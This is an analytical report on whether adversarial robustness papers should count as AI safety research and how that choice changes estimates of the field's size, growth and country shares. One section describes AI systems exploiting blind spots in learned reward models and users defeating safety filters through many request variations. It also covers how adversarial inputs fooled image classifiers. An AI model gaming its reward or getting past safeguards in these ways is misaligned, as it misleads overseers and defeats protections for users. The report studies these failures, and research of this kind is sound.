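Individual examples show that the two groups of researchers overlap. In a comment on the forum post *What are good alignment conference papers*, the user Dan H sorted his publications by topic. He is evidently Dan Hendrycks, since the list includes the benchmark of common image corruptions that Hendrycks published with Thomas Dietterich. He put *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* under alignment and *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* under robustness to adversaries. Both papers appeared at major machine learning conferences.

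*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks wrote with Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, creates six co-author links. If Carlini is classified as a robustness researcher and Schulman and Steinhardt as alignment researchers, the number of links between the two fields is four when Hendrycks counts as a robustness researcher and three when he counts as an alignment researcher. The paper is also a research agenda, and people can agree on a list of problems without running experiments together.

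Very large author lists are even weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 has more than 90 authors, including Dietterich and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the early research agendas for alignment. In an unweighted network, this report would create over 4,000 links, more than 600 times as many as *Unsolved Problems*, although many of those people may never have worked closely together.

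A ten-paper pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives slight evidence that research methods have also stayed separate. All three red-teaming papers and the only robustness paper used worst-case or adversarial testing, but none of the six papers on human feedback or interpretability did.

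## Should robustness papers count as AI safety research?

Researchers have used at least three rules to decide whether a paper counts as AI safety research. Under a subject rule, a paper counts if it addresses the reliable behaviour of AI systems. Under a motive rule, it counts if its authors wrote it to reduce risks from advanced AI. Under a counterfactual rule, it counts only if nobody would have written it without concern about those risks. The rules often give different results for adversarial robustness papers, because many people study robustness for reasons unrelated to advanced AI.

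### The rules in use

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks and three co-authors, classifies work by the problem it addresses. It counts any work on building models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and extremely rare events as safety research, whoever did it. The agenda defines safety research as research "aimed at" making machine learning more beneficial, which sounds like a motive, but researchers' motives don't affect how it classifies their work.

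Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied a kind of motive rule in their 2025 review by rejecting papers that stated no clear need for safe AI. Such a rule depends on what authors choose to write. Some researchers avoid mentioning advanced AI because their colleagues would find it odd, while others may add a sentence about safety because it is fashionable.

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel combined the motive and counterfactual rules in their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, released in December 2020. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors assess safety organisations and to give later reviewers a starting point. They tried to include nearly all formal research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with a safety focus, which came to about 360 items, and added about 570 others less systematically.

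Their main criterion was that the challenge of making transformative AI go well must directly motivate a paper's contents, even if the paper never mentions it. They did not want to include work on adversarial examples wholesale, because they thought it was motivated by capabilities and near-term safety. They also excluded any paper that would probably have been written without concern about transformative AI. Yet their list of technical safety topics includes both "robustness" and "verification", so a robustness paper could be included if concern about transformative AI motivated it.

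The motive and counterfactual rules can classify the same paper differently. If a researcher who worries about advanced AI writes a paper that a car manufacturer would otherwise have paid someone else to write, the paper passes the motive rule but fails the counterfactual one. The opposite happens if a donor with the same worry funds a mathematician who only finds the problem interesting.

### The dispute over DeepMind's papers

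A researcher commenting on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, whom Riedel addresses as Jacob, objected that the list favoured large organisations. He was evidently Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems*. The commenter mentions his own work with "Aditi" and "Percy", and Steinhardt wrote an early paper on provable defences with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang.

Steinhardt gave the example of two 2019 papers with Hendrycks as first author. The database included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, but not the benchmark of common image corruptions, which had four times as many citations. The main difference he could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He also asked why the database left out work by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen in Zico Kolter's group on proving that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. He thought the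 bias mostly affected junior PhD students, and admitted that he was "obviously biased" himself.

Riedel replied that the database favoured safety organisations, not large ones. He and Deibel had found papers by asking those organisations for lists and by searching the references of review articles. A DeepMind paper could therefore be included because DeepMind had listed it, while a similar university paper would be included only if a review article cited it. In 2019, 73 of the 92 technical safety papers in traditional formats came from the 17 organisations, but the search method makes this poor evidence of where the research took place.

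He then gave a reason, unrelated to the search, for leaving out Hendrycks's papers. He thought they would have appeared even if nobody's research had been motivated by transformative AI. He added the papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen for now, but guessed that they would be removed in the next review.

Steinhardt answered that if Wong's and Cohen's papers were removed, about half of DeepMind's should be too, since they covered almost identical topics and some were follow-ups to Wong's paper. Riedel agreed and said he would drop most of those as well. Both now thought similar papers should be treated the same way, but they disagreed about whether to include them, and neither was still defending the original list.

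Riedel and Steinhardt disagreed partly because they considered different counterfactuals. Riedel asked whether the work would still exist in a world without concern about transformative AI. Steinhardt asked whether someone else would soon have written a similar paper. He accepted that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years, but thought it unreasonable to require more than that. He added that most of the listed papers from DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley would fail such a test.

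These counterfactuals can lead to opposite decisions. If two groups that both worry about advanced AI race to the same result, Riedel's test favours their papers because neither would exist without that worry, even though either paper is replaceable. Steinhardt's test favours a highly original paper by someone with no such worry because it is hard to replace, even though it would exist anyway.

Steinhardt and Riedel also used "motivation" differently. Steinhardt warned that judging motives could mean relying on an organisation's brand. Riedel said he meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results that matter for the safety of transformative AI, not whether the author was altruistic. Riedel's definition turns the motive rule into a forecast about the topic, which is closer to a strict subject rule. It also fits poorly with the published criteria, which say the aim is to support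 researchers motivated by the safety of transformative AI.

Steinhardt's best argument was a thought experiment about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. He imagined that a few people at MIRI worked on verifying neural networks while the rest of academia ignored them, and he expected that their papers would get into the database. Verification had in fact become popular, largely because early papers by Wong and Kolter, and by Raghunathan and her colleagues, showed how to make progress. Including the ignored papers but excluding the influential ones would penalise researchers for succeeding.

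Riedel accepted that the imaginary MIRI papers should be left out as well. He conceded that he might have included them, because MIRI would have explained the connection to transformative AI, or might have tricked a non-expert like him into seeing a stronger connection than there was.

Steinhardt proposed adding early work that opened a productive line of research, such as the first papers on adversarial examples by Szegedy and Goodfellow, rather than every robustness paper. Riedel liked the idea but could not apply it because the database was a side project and he lacked the expertise to recognise notable papers. A citation count would not help unless he knew that safety papers had cited the work.

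Steinhardt was right that the original list was inconsistent. Riedel's stricter rule would have made it consistent, but only by removing much of the robustness work. Selecting robustness papers that safety researchers cite would make a better reading list but would distort a study of overlap, for the same reason that the citation search behind Corm's database would.

### Reward models and safeguards must withstand pressure

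A good reason to count robustness research as safety research is that alignment methods can fail under the kind of search that attackers use. For example, Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a system seeking high reward may exploit blind spots in a learned reward function. They conclude that researchers should make these functions adversarially robust and regularly test them for loopholes.

The argument can be written as an equation. Let $r(x)$ be the true value of an output $x$, and let $\hat{r}(x)$ be the score that the reward model gives it:

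$$\hat{r}(x) = r(x) + e(x)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the model's error. A system that searches for the highest $\hat{r}(x)$ tends to find outputs that are good, have a large positive error, or both, and rare errors matter more the harder it searches.

For example, suppose a reward model scores 10,000 possible answers from 0 to 10. It scores 9,999 of them correctly, the highest at 9, but gives a 10 to one worthless answer that should get a 0. Its average error is only 0.001 points, yet a system that picks the top-scoring answer will always pick the worthless one. Worst-case performance, the standard measure in adversarial robustness, is therefore a better measure here than average accuracy.

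Safeguards against misuse have the same weakness. A filter that misses one harmful request in 1,000 looks reliable on average, but a user who tries 1,000 variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each variation independently has that same one-in-1,000 chance.

The argument shows that safety requires robust systems, but not that every robustness paper helps to build them. A defence against tiny changes to photographs may do nothing for a reward model, since a system optimising for reward can produce any output, not just those close to a given starting point. *Unsolved Problems* itself warns against concentrating too heavily on small perturbations, and recommends studying attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender did not foresee.

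### The weak link between image perturbations and real threats

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised much of this literature while it was growing quickly. They found that well over fifty recent papers on defences against small perturbations made nearly the same assumptions, namely that the attacker starts from a random input and may make only small changes to it.

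"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes too small for people to notice, and could not find a compelling one. Many papers mention altered stop signs that fool self-driving cars, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead. Someone who wants to avoid traffic cameras can obscure the number plate. Spammers and malware authors build their inputs from scratch and care only that the message arrives or the program runs.

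Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence under looser rules. Mądry and colleagues' network for recognising handwritten digits had survived many attacks that made small changes to the images. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, its robustness fell to 0%, although a person could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the image at random also worked. It took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake and required no knowledge of the network.

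Any classifier with a non-zero error rate gets some ordinary inputs wrong, so an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until it misclassifies one. Many of the defences increased this error rate, which made the defended networks more vulnerable to this method than undefended ones.

The field's history is another reason not to count all robustness papers as safety research. Gilmer and colleagues point out that much of the work grew out of a surprising observation about neural networks rather than a security concern. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would also work on other problems. By 2018, the best solutions mostly optimised the toy measure directly and did not seem to work elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting such defences as contributions to machine learning instead of security.

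Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with parts of the paper in print. He noted that research on small perturbations can be useful basic science if it reveals how deep networks work, and that such findings might later improve security. He also thought the total number of errors often mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them.

In his view, the value of a defence depends on how often an attacker will be present. Suppose the defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by $c$ and lowers it on attacked inputs by $g$. It reduces errors overall if attacks make up more than this share of inputs:

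$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

In the comparison he cites, one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the kind of attack it was built for. The defence therefore helped about 13 times as much under attack as it hurt on ordinary inputs. Hostile traffic of 7.1% may be unrealistic for a photo-sorting app. During training against a reward model, the search for high scores never stops, so a defence that worked there could be worth using even if it hurt performance on ordinary inputs much more.

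The 2018 criticism is strong, but it applies to small-perturbation defences, not to adversarial robustness as a whole. Gilmer and colleagues encouraged work on realistic attackers, including people who can submit any input that carries the content they want, which describes jailbreak writers well. Their objection also concerned security claims, so a paper could fail their test and still help alignment researchers understand neural networks.

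### Safety or security?

Another way to keep robustness papers out of AI safety is to classify them as AI security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, defining safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks. In their analogy, a checksum can reveal that random noise has corrupted a message, but it won't stop an attacker who alters the message and calculates a new checksum. Protecting against the attacker requires cryptography with a secret key.

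Under this division, alignment and reliability in unfamiliar conditions are safety problems, but adversarial examples and jailbreaks are security problems. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that others disagree. *Unsolved Problems* puts adversarial robustness under safety, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety.

Dividing papers by intent is awkward for research on reward models. When a language model learns to exploit its reward model, there is no attacker, so the harm is unintended and the problem belongs to safety. If a person used the same search method to find and exploit the same flaw, the problem would belong to security. An analyst following this rule would have to separate papers with similar mathematics and experiments according to whether anyone meant to cause the failure.

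*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* instead distinguishes safety from security by objective. Safety work focuses on the consequences of failure, while security work protects particular parts or functions of a system. The paper suggests this distinction could clarify the debate over whether jailbreaks matter. A jailbreak that produces instructions anyone could find in a library may do little harm, but it still shows that a safeguard does not work.

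Both papers describe security as often necessary for safety. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a self-driving car and makes it crash. The two fields therefore have good reason to work together, but this is weak support for counting their papers as one field. Safe AI also depends on secure computer networks and locked server rooms, and hardly anyone would count all research on those as AI safety.

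### Robustness benchmarks and general progress

*Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. It combines models' results on capability benchmarks into a single score and compares that score with their results on safety benchmarks. Results on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability and with the amount of computing power used in training.

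Adversarial robustness scores were highly correlated with capability on static benchmarks, which use a fixed set of difficult inputs. The correlation was relatively low on dynamic benchmarks, where the attack adapts to the model under test. A better score on a static benchmark may therefore reflect only a more capable model, while improvement against adaptive attacks is more likely to require research on robustness itself.

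This gives some support to a counterfactual rule, since developers will pursue general capability whether or not anyone is worried about safety. But the finding is about benchmarks and doesn't show why anyone wrote a particular paper. *Safetywashing* also found high correlations for alignment and scalable oversight, so excluding static robustness work on these grounds would mean excluding much alignment research too.

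### Three papers under the rules

The table applies the rules to three typical papers, along with the division by intent.

| Paper | Subject rule | Motive rule | Counterfactual rule | Division by Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defence against small changes to images | Counts | Usually excluded | Excluded | Security |
| A study of jailbreaks | Counts | Depends on the authors | Probably excluded | Security |
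| A study of reward-model robustness | Counts | Usually counts | Unclear | Safety |

The image defence counts only under the subject rule, since its authors probably wanted to understand neural networks or protect ordinary products. The jailbreak study is harder to classify because its authors might worry about future systems or just enjoy getting around safeguards, and companies that sell chatbots would want those safeguards tested either way.

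The reward-model study is the strongest candidate for safety research, but even it might fail the counterfactual rule, because companies have commercial reasons to fund some of this work whether or not they worry about advanced AI. A strict counterfactual rule would therefore exclude some alignment research as well as some robustness research, and its effect on the balance between them is hard to predict.

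Classifying papers by subject is the most practical rule for a study of thousands of papers, because titles and abstracts usually show what a paper is about. They only sometimes show why it was written, and they never show whether someone else would have done the work. Classifying by motive would also bias a study of overlap, because it would keep only the robustness researchers who already shared alignment researchers' concerns.

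The subject rule's weakness is that it treats all three papers alike, so an analyst should label papers on image perturbations, attacks on language models and reward-model robustness separately. Readers could then include or exclude each group and see how the result changes. Riedel and Deibel's database allows something similar. They kept many of the papers they had rejected and tagged them "NotSafety", with a separate tag for borderline cases, so another researcher could apply a different rule to the same collection.

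## How much does counting robustness enlarge estimates of the field's size?

Counting robustness papers as safety research makes the field look about 15% larger in one published count and about 70% larger in another. The most widely quoted estimate is that safety makes up 2% of AI research. Its publisher gives no breakdown by topic, so the effect of counting robustness papers on that figure is unknown.

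### Where the 2% comes from

In April 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) published *The state of global AI safety research* to show how fast safety research was growing and who produced it. The report counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of all AI research. A year later, *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, also about 2%.

ETO's data now run to 2024. Its country table lists 11,829 safety articles from American organisations, or 21% of the world total. This implies a total of about 56,000, though it could be anywhere from 55,000 to 58,000 because the percentage is rounded. The same calculation on ETO's table for AI as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles. Safety would then be about 3% of AI research, so the 2% figure looks out of date even under ETO's own definition.

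That definition covers work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. ETO calls it "broad by design". Its list of topics includes adversarial inputs, unfamiliar data, noise, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, and user training. Research agendas don't count, which would probably rule out *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Papers that rely on better benchmark scores to show their value are less likely to count, which could exclude some robustness papers, since researchers often judge a new defence by its benchmark score.

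To apply the definition to millions of articles, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these and agreed with the staff on 75%. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly keyword matches, to label a larger set of articles automatically, and trained a statistical model on those labels. In a test against the staff's labels, the model found 79.8% of the safety articles, and 73.1% of the articles it classed as safety research had the same label from staff.

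If those rates held for the whole database, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out. About 41,000 of the 56,000 articles would be correctly labeled, and the model would have missed about 10,000 others, for a true total of 51,000. But the staff chose their articles partly from safety conferences and workshops, so safety research was probably much more common in the test than in AI research generally. About 1.8 million AI articles are not about safety, and wrongly accepting just 1% of them would add 18,000 to the count.

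ETO breaks the safety total down by country, organisation and company. The 2024 post also lists five themes from prominent clusters: data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar data. At least two of these are robustness topics, but the post doesn't include paper counts for each theme. Another researcher could work these out, because ETO applies the same safety model to individual works in OpenAlex, a large open database of publications.

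### Removing robustness from a count

Suppose a count contains $N$ safety papers and robustness makes up a share $r$ of them. The other subjects then have $N(1-r)$ papers, and including robustness multiplies that remainder by

$$\frac{N}{N(1-r)} = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The factor is 1.11 if robustness is 10% of the count and 2 if it is half. An error in $r$ matters more when $r$ is large. A rise from 10% to 20% moves the factor from 1.11 to 1.25, but a rise from 50% to 60% moves it from 2 to 2.5.

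The table shows safety's share of all AI papers in Toner and Acharya's map, and of conference papers in the 2026 conference classification, before and after removing robustness papers.

| Count | Papers removed | $r$ | Factor | Safety share before | Safety share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya, all papers | Three robustness clusters | 40% | 1.7 | 0.80% | 0.48% |
| Toner and Acharya, relevant papers only | Relevant robustness papers | 44–46% | 1.8 | 0.65–0.67% | 0.36–0.37% |
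| Conference classification | Adversarial robustness | 13% | 1.15 | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Conference classification | Adversarial robustness and red-teaming | 25% | 1.3 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Conference classification | Those two and safeguards | 34% | 1.5 | 4.2% | 2.8% |

The conference classification gives a smaller factor partly because its narrower definition of safety probably excluded most work on image classifiers. Suppose 2% of the 55,794 conference papers, or about 1,100, were on adversarial images and the model had put them in other classes. Moving them into the safety class would raise safety from 4.2% to 6.2% of all papers. Robustness would then be 41% of the safety total and the factor would be 1.7, the same as for Toner and Acharya. The 2% is invented, but it shows that the same conference papers can produce either factor, depending on how safety is defined.

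No single correction works for every estimate. Dividing ETO's 2% by 1.7, for example, means assuming that ETO's count has the same mix of topics as eight clusters from 2021, none of which was about bias or fairness.

The papers that remain after subtracting robustness aren't all alignment research either. In Toner and Acharya's data, 55% of the remaining papers are on interpretability and the rest are on reward learning, much of it about robots that copy people. In the conference classification, alignment training and scalable oversight account for 621 papers, or 31% of the remainder and 1.1% of all conference papers. Some of the other remaining papers, especially those on interpretability, may help with alignment, but the label doesn't show which.

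### How many robustness papers are there?

Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, he said it had more than 1,000 papers (Carlini 2018). It had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. That is nearly six times the number of safety papers of every kind in the conference classification, although the classification covers only three venues.

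A research group at Waseda has continued Carlini's list with a classifier trained on his entries. The classifier gives more weight to distinctive words and accepts any arXiv paper that scores at least 40%. In tests, it nearly always ranked a paper from Carlini's list above one that was not on it. By 1 September 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers.

Even if the papers are ranked well, 40% may be the wrong threshold. Many of the papers accepted for August 2026 are about attacks on image models, but others cover jailbreaks, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. One is about using machine learning to detect SQL injection, an ordinary attack on websites, so it may not be about the robustness of machine learning. Several others are about making a language model's safety training withstand attack, and an analyst could reasonably count those as alignment research.

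Carlini's list puts a loose upper limit on how much arXiv work on adversarial examples could have added to ETO's total. If all 13,697 papers dated from 2019–2024 and ETO counted them all as safety research, they would make up 24% of the 56,000 articles and would have enlarged the total by a factor of 1.3. The real contribution must be smaller, because the list includes papers from before 2019 and after 2024.

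Based on ETO's own data, the contribution could be much larger. Its separate page on adversarial machine learning lists 8,984 articles from Chinese organisations between 2019 and 2024, or 27% of the total, which implies about 33,000 articles worldwide. ETO's database includes journals and conferences as well as arXiv, and its topic may also be wider than Carlini's. ETO assigns topics by comparing each article's text with Wikipedia articles, so it may have included some papers on generative adversarial networks.

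The 33,000 articles on adversarial machine learning cannot all be in the safety count. Chinese organisations have 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning and 6,772 on safety, so at least 2,212 of their adversarial articles, about a quarter, are not counted as safety research. Indian organisations also have more adversarial articles than safety articles, 3,848 to 2,327. ETO's definition of safety research includes adversarial inputs, but its model evidently does not classify every article on adversarial machine learning as safety research.

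That leaves at most about 31,000 adversarial articles in the safety count, or 55% of it. Including them would enlarge the count by a factor of 2.2, and excluding them would reduce safety's share of AI research from 3% to 1.4%. If half of the 33,000 were in the count, they would make up 29% of it, the factor would be 1.4, and safety's share would fall to 2.1%. Nothing ETO has published shows which estimate is closer to the truth. Both estimates cover only adversarial work, so adding research on noise and unfamiliar data would increase the robustness share.

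### Counting people instead of papers

Estimates of the number of people in the field usually start with a list of safety organisations. One such count in 2025 found about 600 full-time staff doing technical work at nearly 70 organisations. The list included some university groups, such as Jacob Steinhardt's, but it would have missed an academic who studied attacks on image classifiers in an ordinary computer science department. One reader objected that the count measured how many people work at AI safety organisations, which is probably far fewer than the number who work on AI safety.

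Paper counts include many of these academics. The Waseda list has 226 papers for August 2026 alone. Even with three authors each, that would be 678 author credits, some for the same people, compared with about 600 staff in the headcount. Including robustness could therefore enlarge a paper count greatly while adding little to a headcount of safety organisations. The 2025 headcount put adversarial robustness in a mixed category with scalable oversight and other subjects, so its totals don't separate robustness from those subjects.

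In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech tried to estimate what such headcounts miss. He wanted to know whether safety was as neglected as donors believed. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, then calculated the share of their work that might help to control artificial general intelligence:

$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

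$C$ is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and $CS$ is the part of $C$ that also makes current systems safer. $S$ is the share that aims directly at the safety of current systems, and $SL$ is the part of $S$ that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech gave robustness as an example of work that belongs in both capabilities and safety, since a system that breaks under noise is neither capable nor safe.

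To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose 90% of AI work is on capabilities and 10% of that work also makes current systems safer, while another 5% is directly on safety. If 20% of current safety work helps in the long term, $SR$ is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 2.8%. For 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 2,520 people. Leech then discounted academic work by 80% because it was not aimed at the long-term problem, which would leave the equivalent of about 500 people.

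$SL$ appears in both parts of the formula, so halving it halves the result. Leech concluded that academics might contribute about as much as the explicitly safety-focused groups, but warned that the model relied on his own assumptions and that readers should not trust its average results.

Some commenters thought the 80% discount was too small. One, Buck, argued that alignment probably needs people who are trying to solve it, and guessed that the safety-focused groups did about 70% of the work when weighted by value. Another pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because many academics study animals. These doubts seem justified for defences against tiny image changes, since Gilmer and colleagues found little sign that the best methods worked on other problems. A much smaller discount would make sense for research on reward model robustness.

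### Growth rates

Including robustness can make the field appear to grow faster or slower, depending on the period. The growth of the total is an average of the growth of its parts, weighted by their sizes in the starting year:

$$g = r_0\, g_R + (1-r_0)\, g_O$$

Here $r_0$ is robustness's initial share, $g_R$ is its growth and $g_O$ is the growth of everything else. In the years that Toner and Acharya studied, robustness research was starting to grow rapidly while reward learning was already established, so including robustness raised the overall growth rate.

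More recent data suggest that including adversarial work lowers the field's measured growth rate. Between 2019 and 2024, American organisations' safety articles increased by 66% in ETO's data, but their articles on adversarial machine learning fell by 9%. If adversarial work made up 30% of American safety articles in 2019 and shrank at that rate, the other 70% must have grown by 98% to produce the overall 66%. Chinese adversarial articles grew by 105%, but Chinese safety articles grew by 365%, so including adversarial work probably lowered the growth rate there too.

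These calculations assume that adversarial articles inside the safety count grew at the same rate as those outside it, which may be wrong. ETO warns that its data for the two most recent years may be incomplete, so growth measured up to 2024 may be too low.

The conference classification shows how much the growth rate depends on the starting level. Safety rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, a 25-fold increase. If work on adversarial images had made up another 1% of papers in both years and the team had counted it as safety, the increase would have been only sevenfold, from 1.3% to 9.3%, even though the number of additional safety papers would have been almost the same.

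### Comparisons between countries

China's position in safety research depends heavily on how much robustness research the count includes. In ETO's data, American organisations have 1.7 times as many safety articles as Chinese ones, but Chinese organisations have 1.5 times as many articles on adversarial machine learning. Seven of the ten organisations with the most safety articles are American. Nine of the ten with the most adversarial machine learning articles are Chinese, and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

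Chinese organisations also lead among the most-cited tenth of adversarial articles, with 1,084 compared with 854 from American organisations, so their lead in adversarial research does not come only from rarely cited papers. American adversarial articles still have more citations on average.

To see what removing this work would do, suppose the same share of each country's adversarial articles is in the safety count.

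| Share of adversarial articles removed | American safety articles left | Chinese safety articles left | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,829 | 6,772 | 1.7 to 1 |
| A quarter | 10,313 | 4,526 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Half | 8,797 | 2,280 | 3.9 to 1 |

Adding adversarial articles would instead shrink the American lead, to 1.3 to 1 if half were already in the count and ETO added the other half. A claim that China is far behind on safety can therefore be fair or exaggerated, depending on the definition used. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so it probably undercounts China's output under any definition.

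Country shares can change for reasons unrelated to research. In ETO's three editions, the American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21%. The last two editions cover five of the same years, and American output grew between 2019 and 2024, so a real decline can't explain such a steep fall. Changes to the database are a more likely cause. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026), the post that introduced the latest edition, mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations.

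### How the 2% can mislead

The news site Semafor reported the 2% figure in April 2024 and said it raised questions about public and private priorities. It added that safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 but only 1% of Chinese ones. The article explained that ETO used a broad definition, but readers can't tell from the percentages alone that robustness affects the comparison. In the 2019–2024 data, safety makes up 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones. For adversarial machine learning, the shares are 2.3% and 2.0%.

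A similar figure appeared the following month, when twenty-five experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, called on world leaders to act on AI risks before a safety summit. The University of Oxford (2024) announcement of their article said that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. The next sentence was about preventing misuse and recklessness, including with autonomous systems that pursue goals, so a reader could easily assume that the 1–3% was research on controlling such systems. If the estimate used a definition like ETO's, it also included work on gender bias and altered photographs, and the share for controlling autonomous systems would be much lower.

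The 2% can also make safety work look scarcer than it is. ETO compares safety articles with all AI research, about 10% of which is on medical uses. Many of those papers apply existing methods to a disease or a type of scan, and researchers doing that work may have little reason to write about AI safety. At the three leading machine learning conferences, where researchers present many of the methods, safety made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026, even under a narrower definition. Companies also do safety work that they never publish, so Semafor's observation that OpenAI was not a major contributor in ETO's data shows only that OpenAI published little.

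A government deciding how much to spend on alignment would need a count of alignment papers, and probably data on staff and budgets. It could not learn how much alignment research already exists from ETO's 2% figure, even if robustness were excluded.
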